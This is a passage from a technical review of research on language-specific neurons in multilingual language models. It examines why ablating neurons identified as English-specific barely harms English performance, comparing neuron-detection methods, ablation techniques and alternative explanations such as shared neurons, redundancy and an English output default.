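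The weight λ controls how much frequent firing can make up for a lack of specificity. In the worked example above, a λ of 1 gives the Thai neuron a score of 0.12, the three-language neuron 0.59 and the shared neuron 0.68. Raising λ to 2 changes the scores to −0.48, −0.01 and −0.02, which puts the shared neuron ahead of the three-language one. If λ is too high, the selection fills up with neurons that fire often in every language. Zhang and colleagues choose λ automatically to keep these general neurons out of the two language classes.

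With a threshold of 0.45, the shared neuron in the example is general because its firing rate exceeds the threshold in all four languages. With the threshold of 0.515 that Tang and colleagues used for LLaMA-2 70B, its Thai rate of 0.5 would be slightly too low for it to count as general. It would also be unlikely to be selected as language-related, because it fires at nearly the same rate in each language. Most neurons fall outside all three classes. At most 5% can be general, because each general neuron has all ten of its firing rates in the top 5%.

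Zhang and colleagues also measured firing rates on responses to mathematics problems in each language, rather than on Wikipedia articles. Their general neurons are those that fire often while the model writes solutions in all ten languages, so some may have more to do with arithmetic than with language.

### Removing neurons from two mathematics models

Zhang and colleagues tested MistralMathOctopus and MetaMathOctopus, two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Other researchers had made both by training existing mathematics models further on problems in several languages. The ten test languages were English, Chinese, Russian, German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Swahili, Thai and Bengali. The problems came from MGSM, a common multilingual test of school mathematics, and MSVAMP, which served as a check on less familiar problems.

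For each language, they ran three ablations. The first removed the language-specific neurons, the second also removed the language-related ones, and the third removed the general ones too. They mainly measured accuracy, but also reported perplexity.

For most languages, switching off a language's neurons mainly harmed that language, and switching off its related neurons as well harmed it more. Removing the related neurons did little harm to other languages, even though each of these neurons also belongs to at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the overlap is spread out. The related neurons for French, for example, overlap a little with many languages but not very much with any single one.

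English was the exception. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on it "negligible" and "entirely different" from what happened in the other languages. They also counted the neurons that their method assigned to each language in MistralMathOctopus on MGSM:

| | Language-specific | Language-related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46 | 603 | 649 |
| Average of the other nine languages | 613 | 2,006 | 2,619 |

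English has about a thirteenth as many specific neurons as the other languages have on average, and about three-tenths as many related ones. In total, the English ablation removes a quarter as many neurons, which by itself should reduce the damage.

Accuracy on MGSM is also not very sensitive to small effects. The benchmark has 250 problems per language, and the intact model solved 189 of them (75.6%) in English. Losing five problems would lower the score by two percentage points, a change that would be hard to distinguish from chance. A "negligible" effect on English therefore rules out a collapse like those seen in other languages, but not a slight weakening.

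The choice of problems seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues identified neurons using MGSM and again using MSVAMP, and 81% of the language-specific neurons and 92% of the language-related ones overlapped. They used the same problems to find the neurons and to test the ablation, which may exaggerate how well the neurons fit their languages. But this should have helped the method find important English neurons too, so it does not explain why the ablation spared English.

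### The hypothesis that English neurons are shared by every language

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that English has many language-related neurons, which would explain both the small effect and the low counts. Because English serves as a pivot, the model would also use those neurons for nearly all other languages, so the method would class them as general. The ablation would then remove only the few neurons that English does not share so widely.

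The neuron counts support only part of this. A general neuron fires often in all ten languages, so it adds one to each language's total. Reclassifying neurons as general therefore cannot explain why English has about 2,000 fewer specific and related neurons than the average for the other languages. Either English has fewer frequently firing neurons, or many of its neurons are shared with several languages but scored too high to be in the selected 1%.

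The counts fit better if a model uses a common set of neurons for all ten languages and few others for English, much as Tang and colleagues speculated. This would also explain the ablation result, because the English set would then contain few of the neurons the model needs for English.

Sharing can hide a language's neurons in this way, as it does for Chinese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that removing Chinese-specific neurons from Llama 3.1 did little harm to Chinese. The loss rose by 0.33 when the neurons were chosen by LAPE, by 0.10 with Zhang and colleagues' method and by 0.01 with the paper's own method. But when the researchers removed 232 neurons that their method assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese, the loss rose by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. Chinese had seemed little affected because most of its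 neurons were labelled as shared. English may also share most of its neurons, but with every language in the test rather than with one similar language.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model with MAPO, a method that samples several answers to a question in another language and trains the model to prefer those that a translation system scores as closest to the English answer. After training on Chinese and German, average accuracy across the ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. The two trained languages lost an average of 37 specific neurons each and gained 232 related ones, and the remaining languages changed almost as much. The number of general neurons also rose. Tying languages more closely to English thus increased sharing, as the hypothesis predicts. But the model also became better at mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra general neurons to improved knowledge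 of the task.

Zhang and colleagues ablate all three classes at once, which should harm English if it depends on general neurons. They show the result for English only in a heat map and do not discuss it. Even a severe drop would be weak evidence that the general neurons have a special connection to English. The same general neurons are removed in every row of the grid, so the English ablation differs from the German one only in the language neurons it adds. Removing the general neurons probably harms every language, so a collapse in English would show only that English needs them, which nobody doubts.

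General neurons also dominate the middle layers, and they peak again in the last layer, perhaps because all the languages draw on one vocabulary there. Zhang and colleagues found the specific and related neurons mostly in the early layers and again towards the end, with almost none in between. Tang and colleagues' counts show the same gap for English, but here it appears in all ten languages. If the model does pass through a pivot in its middle layers, the neurons involved are mostly general, and removing one language's own neurons leaves them active.

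### Two studies that do not settle the question

Some other well-known work on language neurons measured something different, so it does not directly confirm or refute the English exception. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that can tell one language from five others. They gave each model 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged every neuron's output over each text. For each neuron, they ranked the 3,000 texts by that average and calculated the average precision, which is 1 if all the texts in the target language come first and about 0.17 if the order is random. For each language they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, since a neuron that is reliably low on French text also identifies French.

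This method assigns exactly 2,000 neurons to every language, so it cannot show whether English has fewer than the others. Kojima and colleagues also count neurons more broadly, listing about 1.36 million in Llama-2 7B, nearly four times Tang and colleagues' figure. The larger figure matches the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks.

More importantly, Kojima and colleagues fixed each neuron at its median output for the target language instead of removing it, then checked whether the model wrote in that language. Starting from an empty prompt, Llama-2 7B wrote English 83% of the time without any intervention and 89% with the English neurons fixed. Fixing the Chinese neurons raised the share of Chinese from 0% to 50%. The change for English was small because a model that already writes mostly English has little room to write more, so it is not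 another case of the exception. In the smallest XGLM model, fixing the English neurons raised the share of English from 40% to 89%. The English neurons can therefore influence the output language, but the experiment doesn't show whether English would suffer without them.

*Language Arithmetics* comes closer. It found the same shortage of English neurons in four newer models and tried switching them off, but it did not measure how much worse the models became at English. The researchers asked 70 questions in English while switching off the neurons for one major language after another, and recorded the language of the answers. Some answers were still in English after the English neurons were switched off.

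Setting the neurons to zero did not produce the language changes that the study reports. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama 3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, where values between 0 and −2 also failed. The SiLU function never goes below about −0.28, so the neurons cannot take these values in normal use. The few answers in Spanish, French or Russian may therefore result from the unnatural input to later layers rather than the loss of anything the English neurons normally contribute. The fact that zeroing failed is consistent with the English exception, but it is evidence only about which language the model writes in.

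## Whether the exception survives other ways of finding neurons

English performance might remain intact after ablation because neurons chosen by how often they fire can contribute very little. If so, a method that selects neurons by their contribution should find some that English performance depends on.

### Importance as a change in the layer's output

Zhao and colleagues measure contribution directly. Their method, Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), compares a layer's output with and without a given neuron. Let h be the vectors that enter layer i, T_i the layer's computation, and T_i∖N the same computation with the weights of neuron N set to zero. The importance of N for a document c is the size of the difference:

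Imp(N | c) = ‖(T_i∖N)(h) − T_i(h)‖

For a feed-forward neuron at a single position, this is the length of the term that the neuron adds to the block's output:

|act(xW1)_j × (xW3)_j| × ‖row j of W2‖

PLND also scores neurons in the attention blocks. For the matrices that determine which positions attend to which, it approximates the score by the change in the attention weights. The "parallel" in its name refers to a matrix calculation that scores all the neurons in a block at once.

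A neuron belongs to a language if its importance reaches a threshold ε on every document in that language:

{N : Imp(N | c) ≥ ε for every document c}

This rule does not compare languages, so it assigns a neuron that matters for every document in every language to all of them. Zhao and colleagues still call such a neuron language-specific.

### Many English neurons or few

Zhao and colleagues compared the sets for each pair of languages, using the share of one language's neurons that also belong to the other:

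overlap(x, y) = (number of neurons in both sets) / (number of neurons in y's set)

In both Vicuna and Mistral, the neurons for English overlapped relatively little with those for other languages. The researchers take this to mean that English has "a predominant number of language-specific neurons". LAPE, by contrast, finds fewer such neurons for English than for any other language.

If only a small share of English neurons are also French neurons, the English set may be large, or the two sets may have few neurons in common, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of size. Comparing the overlap as a share of each set would distinguish these cases. If 100 neurons belong to both languages and make up 10% of the English set but 25% of the French one, English has 1,000 neurons and French has 400. Zhao and colleagues draw their conclusion from the ratios and do not give the counts.

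Still, the two methods could easily disagree, as two hypothetical neurons show. The first fires on 60% of English tokens and 5% of tokens in other languages, but adds a vector of length 0.01. The second fires on at least half of the tokens in every language and adds a vector of length 1. LAPE would label the first neuron English, but not the second. With a threshold of 0.5, PLND would reject the first and assign the second to every language, including English. If the model processes English mainly with neurons of the second kind, LAPE can find few English neurons where PLND finds many.

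Requiring a neuron to matter for every document probably makes it harder for neurons to qualify as English ones, because Zhao and colleagues used 180,000 English texts and only 20,000 Chinese ones. A neuron with a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling below the threshold on any one text would stay above it on all the Chinese texts 82% of the time, but on all the English texts only 17% of the time. A large set of English neurons would therefore be more surprising than it looks.

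The low overlap counts against the idea that English neurons go unlabelled because every language shares them. If every language did share them, a method that can assign a neuron to several languages should find that English overlaps heavily with the rest.

### Whose neurons Zhao and colleagues removed

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model reads the query, works in English, and then writes the answer. To test this, they divided each model into early, middle and final layers and removed language-specific neurons from one part at a time. On the XQuAD reading-comprehension test, removing them from the early layers lowered the English score by 0.5 points in Vicuna and 0.9 in Mistral, and lowered the average score in the other languages by 7.9 and 7.4 points. Removing the same number of random neurons from those layers changed no average by more than one point.

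No English neurons were removed to produce these figures, although they resemble the English exception. The detailed results show that Zhao and colleagues removed the German, Chinese and Spanish neurons in turn, each time testing that language and English. The English figure is the average of the three English scores. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, calculated from the scores before and after removal.

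| Model and neurons removed | Early layers: English | Early layers: the neurons' own language | Middle layers: English | Middle layers: the neurons' own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, German | −1.8 | −9.6 | −9.2 | −8.6 |
| Vicuna, Chinese | +0.2 | −10.8 | −12.5 | −10.3 |
| Vicuna, Spanish | −1.4 | −3.3 | −28.0 | −27.1 |
| Mistral, German | −0.6 | −6.1 | −2.8 | −5.3 |
| Mistral, Chinese | −0.3 | −9.4 | −2.2 | −11.4 |
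| Mistral, Spanish | −1.7 | −6.6 | −6.8 | −9.2 |

The published average loss of 0.5 for Vicuna includes an error. Its English score rose from 57.5 to 57.7 without the Chinese neurons, but the detailed results list the gain as 2.0 instead of 0.2. Calculated from the three scores, the average loss is about 1.0.

In the experiments on mathematics, general knowledge and summarisation, the English score also comes from a model that has lost another language's neurons. The experiment described earlier, in which Vicuna could no longer summarise French news, removed each language's own neurons but covered only French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. So no experiment with PLND has tested the exception.

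The XQuAD result also depends on where the early layers end. Zhao and colleagues chose the boundary by removing Chinese neurons and looking for the setting that harmed English least and Chinese most on XQuAD, the same test they used for the reported result. With eight early layers in Vicuna, Chinese lost 10.6 points against the baseline used for this tuning, but with six it lost only 0.4. In Mistral they chose six layers, with which English lost 0.3 points, rather than eight, with which it lost 3.8. The German and Spanish results are a partial check because they weren't used to choose the boundary. The gap between English and the other language is still large in three of the four combinations of language and model, but in Vicuna removing the Spanish neurons lowered the Spanish score only about two points more than the English score.

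In Vicuna's middle layers, ablation hurt English about as much as the other languages, with published average losses of 15.9 and 15.3 points respectively. On a general-knowledge test, removing the Spanish neurons from the middle attention blocks alone cut the English score from 57.8% to 20.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model relies on English in these layers. But the same result would appear if PLND had labelled as Spanish some neurons that every language needs, which its definition allows.

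### Relevance to the prediction

PLND measures a neuron's effect on its own layer, but that change may not affect later layers. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) instead measures a neuron's relevance to the model's prediction. The method starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, so that the total stays the same at every layer. The share a neuron receives is its relevance.

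They do not simply keep the neurons with the highest relevance. For each neuron n and language, they collect its relevance R over many texts and calculate the kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution is dominated by rare extreme values:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. After normalising the values within each layer, they look for neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

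This favours neurons that matter a lot on a few texts. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron whose relevance alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 has a kurtosis of 1, although it contributes a hundred times as much on average. CRANE would tend to leave out neurons with the steady contribution that PLND requires, so the two methods may select very different neurons even though both measure contribution.

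Le and Li masked the selected neurons in LLaMA-2 7B by setting their outputs to zero. They also masked neurons chosen by LAPE and an equal number of random ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MMLU, C-Eval and Belebele, three multiple-choice tests.

| Neurons masked | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, by LAPE | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
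| English, by CRANE | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Random, matched to the English set | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Removing the neurons selected for English lowered the English score by 11.0 points, compared with 3.3 points for the random set. Ablating English-specific neurons can therefore hurt English performance.

However, those neurons are hardly specific to English. Removing them lowered the English score by 7.7 points more than removing the random set did, and the Vietnamese score by 8.7 points more. All three tests have four options per question, so guessing gives a score of 25%. Removing the English neurons erased 53% of the intact model's lead over guessing in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the English score almost as much as removing the English neurons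 did. The three tests also differ in content, so a point on one is hard to compare with a point on another.

On these tests, English was not exceptional under LAPE, because no language lost much accuracy when its own LAPE neurons were ablated. In the LAPE row, English accuracy did not change, but ablating the Vietnamese and Chinese neurons did no clear harm to performance in those languages either, and Vietnamese accuracy rose to 38.3%.

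Le and Li also had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Masking the English CRANE neurons lowered the English score from 3.2 to 1.6, but masking random neurons lowered it to 2.1, so most of the drop did not depend on which neurons they masked.

Le and Li then masked the same neurons in the chat version of the model, without searching for new ones. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points in English and 7.0 in Vietnamese. The grades for open answers fell by 2.0 in English, 2.4 in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese. Le and Li report no random control for the chat model, but masking neurons selected for English now lowered Vietnamese scores more than English ones on both kinds of test.

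### Attention heads

An attention block consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from other positions separately. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for heads that serve single languages. They multiply each head's output by a number m, which is normally 1, and estimate how much the loss (the average negative log-probability of the next token) would rise if m were 0. A straight-line approximation gives

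loss without the head − loss with it ≈ −m × ∂loss/∂m

so one forward and one backward pass over the text score every head at once. The score counts only the cases in which the derivative is negative, meaning that the head helps. The approximation can be wrong for a step as large as removing a whole head, so they also checked the effect by switching the heads off.

For each language, they took the top 2% of attention heads (14 to 20, depending on the model) and excluded those that scored highly in every language. The table shows how much perplexity on Wikipedia text rose in each language when that language's own heads were ablated.

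| Model | English | English, random heads removed | Range for the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 17% | 1% | 21–63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 3% | 32–117% |
| Mistral-7B | 13% | 2% | 25–77% |

Removing the English-specific heads clearly harms performance in English, but in all three models the harm is smaller than for any other language whose own heads are removed. The low LAPE counts for English cannot explain this, since Liu and colleagues started from the same percentage of heads for every language. The measured gap between English and the others may even understate the real one, because other languages usually need more tokens per word, which spreads the damage to a word over more tokens.

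Excluding the shared heads protects any language that relies mainly on them. In Llama, these heads make up about 5% of the total, more than twice as many as any language's own set. Removing them lowered the quality score for English summaries from 56.2 to 48.0, while removing random heads lowered it only to 54.8. English could therefore lose little when its own heads are removed because it relies heavily on the shared heads, which the method excludes. But the average over the seven languages fell further, from 66.3 to 49.6, so English does not appear to be the language most dependent on shared heads.

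One function of the English heads seems to be making the model write in English. Mistral often summarised articles in English even when the text and instructions were in another language, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. Switching off 5% of its heads, chosen for their importance to English, raised the share to 100%. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) also found English-specific heads by masking heads one after another in a model tested on English and Hindi.

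### Other rankings of feed-forward neurons

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) selected 2% of all feed-forward neurons for each of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They measured the average size of act(xW1)_j × (xW3)_j on each kind of text and picked the neurons with the largest share of their activity on one kind. How much a neuron adds to the layer's output depends on this product and the length of the neuron's row in W2, so the measure is closer to contribution than a firing rate is. But because the selection is based on relative activity, it leaves out neurons that contribute heavily to all four kinds of text.

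They then zeroed between 0.5% and 20% of the neurons and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing an equal number of random ones. In all three models, which had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the damage to English rose more slowly than the damage to Spanish, Chinese or code. They think English ability is spread through the network instead of concentrated in a small set of neurons. They also tested the models on 150 school mathematics problems written in English. Compared with random removal, removing the English neurons lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in Llama-3.2-3B and 2.0 in Mistral-7B, and raised it by 1.3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last two changes amount to three problems or fewer. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points, so solving these problems depended more on neurons that favour code than on neurons that favour English prose.

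The result can depend a lot on how neurons are ranked. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, much as Liu and colleagues scored heads. They tested 17 models, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Zeroing the top Chinese neurons raised the loss more in Chinese than in English in all 17. When they zeroed the top English neurons instead, the difference between the languages was statistically clear in only five.

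A result near zero here could mean either that English was unharmed or that removing the English neurons harmed both languages equally, as one would expect if the neurons were important and shared. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fired for one language, English and Chinese each showed a clear effect in seven of nine models. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, although by these counts the asymmetry only disappears. If English looked exceptional only because researchers chose neurons by activity, one would expect the asymmetry to appear with this ranking, but Wu and colleagues found it when they chose neurons by their effect on the loss.

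### Zeroing a neuron that is already quiet

The effect also depends on how the neurons are ablated. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects a neuron when its activations in one language, whether higher or lower, overlap little with its activations in the others. It found 188 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. As described earlier, replacing their activations with the averages for the other languages raised the loss on English text by 1.47. Setting the same neurons to zero raised it by 0.011, or about 1% in perplexity. The increase was more than a hundred times larger with replacement than with zeroing, whereas for French it was about four times larger (1.21 compared with 0.30).

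English differs because about 70% of English-specific neurons have a negative average activation on English text. The average across all of them is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages. Many are mostly inactive on English and active on other languages, so zeroing them changes little, while replacement activates them. SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B show the same pattern, with losses of about 0.01 after zeroing and of 0.51 and 0.56, respectively, after replacement.

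The rise of 1.47 is therefore weaker evidence that English needs these neurons than it first appears, because replacement may harm English by adding a signal for other languages. A second experiment in the study supports this reading. The researchers tried to make the model switch from English into another language by changing its English neurons and activating those of the target language. When they changed the English neurons with negative averages, 75% of the output was in the target language, compared with 15% when they changed those with positive averages. A control with random neurons moved by a similar distance did almost no harm, which rules out the size of the change as the cause of the harm, but not its direction.

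Zeroing the neurons selected by this newer method also left English almost intact in all three models. But it could hardly have harmed English, because many of those neurons were already barely active on English text.

### The methods compared

The effects in the table are on different scales, so only results within a row are directly comparable. Except where noted in the table, the researchers removed units by setting their output to zero.

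| Method | Selection rule | Size of the English set | Effect on English of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, as tested in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Fires often in one or a few languages and rarely in the rest | 61 neurons (Llama 3.1 8B) | Loss up 0.004 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LAPE adjusted to admit neurons that fire in several languages | 649 neurons (MistralMathOctopus) | "Negligible" change in mathematics accuracy |
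| Zeng and colleagues | Unusually consistent activity within one language | 4.8% of neurons (LLaMA-2 7B) | Perplexity up 10% |
| PLND (Zhao and colleagues) | Changes the layer's output on every document in the language | Described as large, no count given | Not tested |
| CRANE (Le and Li) | Relevance to the prediction concentrated on a few texts in one language | No count given | Accuracy down 11.0 points (random: 3.3) |
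| Attention heads (Liu and colleagues) | Largest estimated effect on the loss, shared heads excluded | Up to 2% of heads | Perplexity up 13–20% (random: 1–3%) |
| Share of activity (Armstrong and colleagues) | Largest share of activity on English text | 2% of neurons | Less damage than Spanish, Chinese or code |
| Activation × gradient (Wu and colleagues) | Largest estimated effect on the loss | Top-ranked fraction of neurons | Clearly greater than the effect on Chinese in 5 of 17 models |
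| Whole distributions (*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*) | Activations in one language overlap little with those in the others | 188 neurons (Llama 3.1 8B) | Loss up 0.011 with zeroing, 1.47 with replacement |

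## Why removing English's neurons may change so little

An English pivot is only one possible reason why a model still performs well in English after its English-specific neurons are removed. The neurons labelled English-specific may not include the ones most important for English, or there may be too few of them to matter. The model may have spare neurons for English, or it may write in English by default when nothing selects another language. The tests may also miss the damage.

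### Neurons that the detector leaves out

Zhang and colleagues exclude from their English list any neuron that is active in all ten languages, even if English depends heavily on it. If English relies mostly on shared neurons, removing the neurons on the list takes away little that English needs. This follows from the definition of the list alone, whether or not the model uses English as a pivot.

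But the same rule also keeps shared neurons off the French list, so it cannot by itself explain why English and French differ. We must also assume that French relies more than English on neurons that aren't shared. Suppose English gets 95% of its useful feed-forward output from shared neurons and French gets 70%. Removing each language's own neurons then removes 5% of that output for English and 30% for French. Using English as a pivot could produce this difference, but so could anything else that makes French depend on extra neurons.

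English's shared alphabet may be part of the explanation. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied LAPE to the same sentences in their usual script and in Latin letters. The two versions of Hindi activated almost entirely different sets of language neurons, whereas shuffling the words of a sentence left most of the set unchanged. Much of what LAPE finds therefore seems to depend on a language's script. Because English shares its alphabet with French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, LAPE will not count a neuron that responds to Latin letters as English-specific.

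The counts in *Language Arithmetics* partly fit this. Llama 3.1 has 781 neurons specific to Hindi and 681 to Chinese, but only 298 to Spanish and 269 to French. But English has only 61, less than a quarter of the French count, even though both languages use the Latin alphabet.

The neurons a detector finds also depend on the other languages in the comparison, as Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out about LAPE in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. One of their language sets pairs English with nine South Asian languages, none usually written in Latin letters. Comparing the effects of ablating the English neurons found with that set and those found with a set of Germanic languages would show how far the exception depends on the comparison languages.

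A more direct control is to remove only the shared neurons and compare the damage with that from removing random neurons in the same layers. All languages will probably suffer, so each language's score should be the damage from removing its own neurons divided by the damage from removing the shared ones. If selection explains the exception, this ratio should be much lower for English than for French or Thai. Le and Li's result gives some support to this explanation, since the neurons most relevant to English mattered about as much to Vietnamese.

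### Fewer neurons removed

The published counts show how unequal the ablations are:

| Neurons removed | English | Average of the other languages | English as a share of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-specific (Zhang and colleagues) | 46 | 613 | 7.5% |
| Language-specific and language-related (Zhang and colleagues) | 649 | 2,619 | 24.8% |
| LAPE, LLaMA-2 70B (Tang and colleagues) | 836 | 5,615 | 14.9% |

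The last average comes from the six other languages that Tang and colleagues tested, whose counts add up to 33,691.

How much this matters depends on how damage grows with the number of neurons removed. Suppose a language loses 40 points of accuracy when 2,619 neurons are removed. If damage is proportional, English should lose about 10 points when 649 neurons are removed, which would be hard to overlook. It should lose only about 0.7 points when just the 46 specific neurons are removed, which could easily be mistaken for noise. But damage may not be proportional. Accuracy might barely change as the first few hundred neurons are removed, then drop sharply over the next thousand.

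A matched-number test removes the same number of neurons for every language. Researchers would have to use smaller sets for the other languages, because loosening the cut-off for English doesn't yield enough neurons. In all four models in *Language Arithmetics*, English has fewer neurons at a 5% cut-off than any other language has at 1%. For French, researchers could remove 46 neurons drawn at random from the French set and matched by layer to the English neurons, then repeat the test with several other draws.

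Another option is a detector that selects the same number of neurons for every language from the start. Mondal and colleagues use one that ranks neurons by how often their activation passes a high percentile and keeps the highest-ranked ones. These are mostly different neurons from the ones LAPE picks, so a result with this detector would not settle the question for LAPE.

A dose–response test removes neurons in steps and plots the damage after each. Tang and colleagues did this for French in LLaMA-2 70B, raising the share of neurons selected as language-specific from 0 to 10%. Perplexity rose strongly in French and Spanish, and much less in other languages. Tang and colleagues report similar results from removing other languages' neurons but show a curve only for French. If English's small number of neurons were the whole explanation, its curve would follow the French one and stop earlier.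 Something else would have to explain an English curve that lay below the French one at the same number of neurons.

Two results from earlier sections count against dose as a complete explanation. Liu and colleagues started from the same percentage of attention heads for every language, and English performance still fell least. Zeng and colleagues removed more neurons for English than for French, but removing the English ones did far less damage. Neither study used LAPE sets, so whether dose explains the LAPE results is still open. If English depends on shared neurons and the detector leaves those out, we would also expect a short English list, so dose and selection may be partly the same explanation.

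### Spare neurons

English performance might also drop only slightly because other neurons can do the same work. A model trained on hundreds of times more English than Chinese has had many more chances to learn several ways of producing the same English word.

Suppose a function fails only when all k of its interchangeable neurons are removed, and an ablation removes each one independently with probability f. The function fails with probability f^k. When f is 10%, a function with one neuron fails 10% of the time and a function with three fails 0.1% of the time. When f is 90%, the figures are 90% and 73%. If English has more of this redundancy than other languages, it should resist small ablations very well but large ones only slightly better than other languages do.

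Neurons can back each other up in this way. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group consists of six neurons, in six different layers, that make words beginning with a vowel more probable after "an". The researchers measured how much an ablation changed the prediction using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an".

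Shilov and colleagues then removed every subset of the six neurons, with nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers switched off. The divergence was 0.06 with all six present and stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when any one was removed. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. One of the neurons could prevent most of this increase on its own, but removing only that neuron changed almost nothing. The researchers call this "redundant voting".

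Not every group works like this. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The study does not show whether English has more redundancy than other languages, because it used mainly English text and did not compare languages.

The "an" neurons help apply a rule specific to English, but LAPE would probably discard a neuron that responds mainly after "an". Such a neuron would be active on only a small share of English tokens, and LAPE's threshold in LLaMA-2 70B was above half of all tokens. A language can thus depend on language-specific neurons that LAPE never selects. This could also happen in other languages, since they have narrow rules too.

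There is little evidence on whether models have more spare neurons for English than for other languages. When Zeng and colleagues removed 17% of neurons at random, perplexity rose by 31% in English and by 46 to 53% in French, Chinese and Vietnamese, as expected if English had more to spare. In Le and Li's random ablation, however, accuracy fell by 3.3 points in English and only 0.4 in Vietnamese. Each study reports only one random set of neurons, and Vietnamese accuracy was closer to chance before the ablation, so it had less room to fall.

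To test for redundancy, researchers could split the English neurons into two halves, A and B, and calculate

interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

If the two halves of the English set can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Repeating this test for French, with sets of the same size, would show whether English is different. The test would miss any substitutes outside the English set, but researchers could look for these by searching for English neurons again after each ablation and removing the new ones too. If a language has many substitutes, its performance should fall only after several rounds.

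### English as the default output

A model that has lost its French neurons might solve a problem written in French correctly but give the solution in English. Zhang and colleagues would mark that answer wrong because they require both the right number and the right language. If the model writes in English by default, it may not need neurons to select English, so removing the English neurons should have little effect.

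Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured this default directly. They used prompts that did not specify the language of the answer, added up the probabilities of all tokens belonging to a language at each of the first three steps of the answer, and subtracted the total for English:

ΔM = M(target language) − M(English)

The average was negative for Hindi, Spanish, French and German, so the models leaned towards English. The researchers assigned tokens to languages by script and word lists, which works better for Hindi than for languages that share many tokens with English. Chat models may lean further towards English. *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that training a model only on English instructions strengthens its preference for English.

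Models sometimes fall back on English when another language's neurons are turned off. LLaMA-2 70B mixed English phrases into a Chinese answer when its Chinese neurons were turned off. Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of Hindi neurons with their averages on English text, and the model continued in fluent English. This second result is weaker evidence that models default to English, because the English averages may push the model towards English.

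The model may fall back on a related language as well as on the one it knows best. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes switching off 1,000 neurons in LLaMA3-8B that seem to move the model's internal representations towards the output language. Many answers became gibberish, but some were coherent and in another language. Italian questions sometimes produced English answers, and Japanese questions sometimes produced Chinese ones.

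*Language Arithmetics* found an order of preference among languages in Llama 3.1 by suppressing them one after another. Suppressing both English and French shifted the answers mainly to Russian. Suppressing Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as well made Russian, Arabic and Chinese more common. Some answers remained in English throughout. These effects required setting the neurons to −1, a value they never take in normal use.

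Models do have English neurons that affect the choice of language. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) gave three small models factual sentences in Indonesian with the answer missing. Setting the English neurons to zero made the English answer more probable relative to the Indonesian one on 84% of the prompts in Qwen, 99% in SeaLLM and 100% in Gemma.

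Setting English neurons to zero probably favours English because these neurons usually have slightly negative activations on Indonesian text, and zeroing them raises those activations. When the researchers instead set them to a low value, the 10th percentile of their activations, the shares fell to 34%, 5% and 10%. English neurons therefore seem to help the model choose English, and setting a neuron to zero does not always switch it off.

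Activating a language's neurons does not reliably switch a model's output to that language, either. Xie and colleagues activated the neurons of a target language in chat models already instructed to answer in that language. The share of answers in the wrong language fell by only 0.83 percentage points on average. Tokens in the target language usually became more probable, but often not by enough to rank first.

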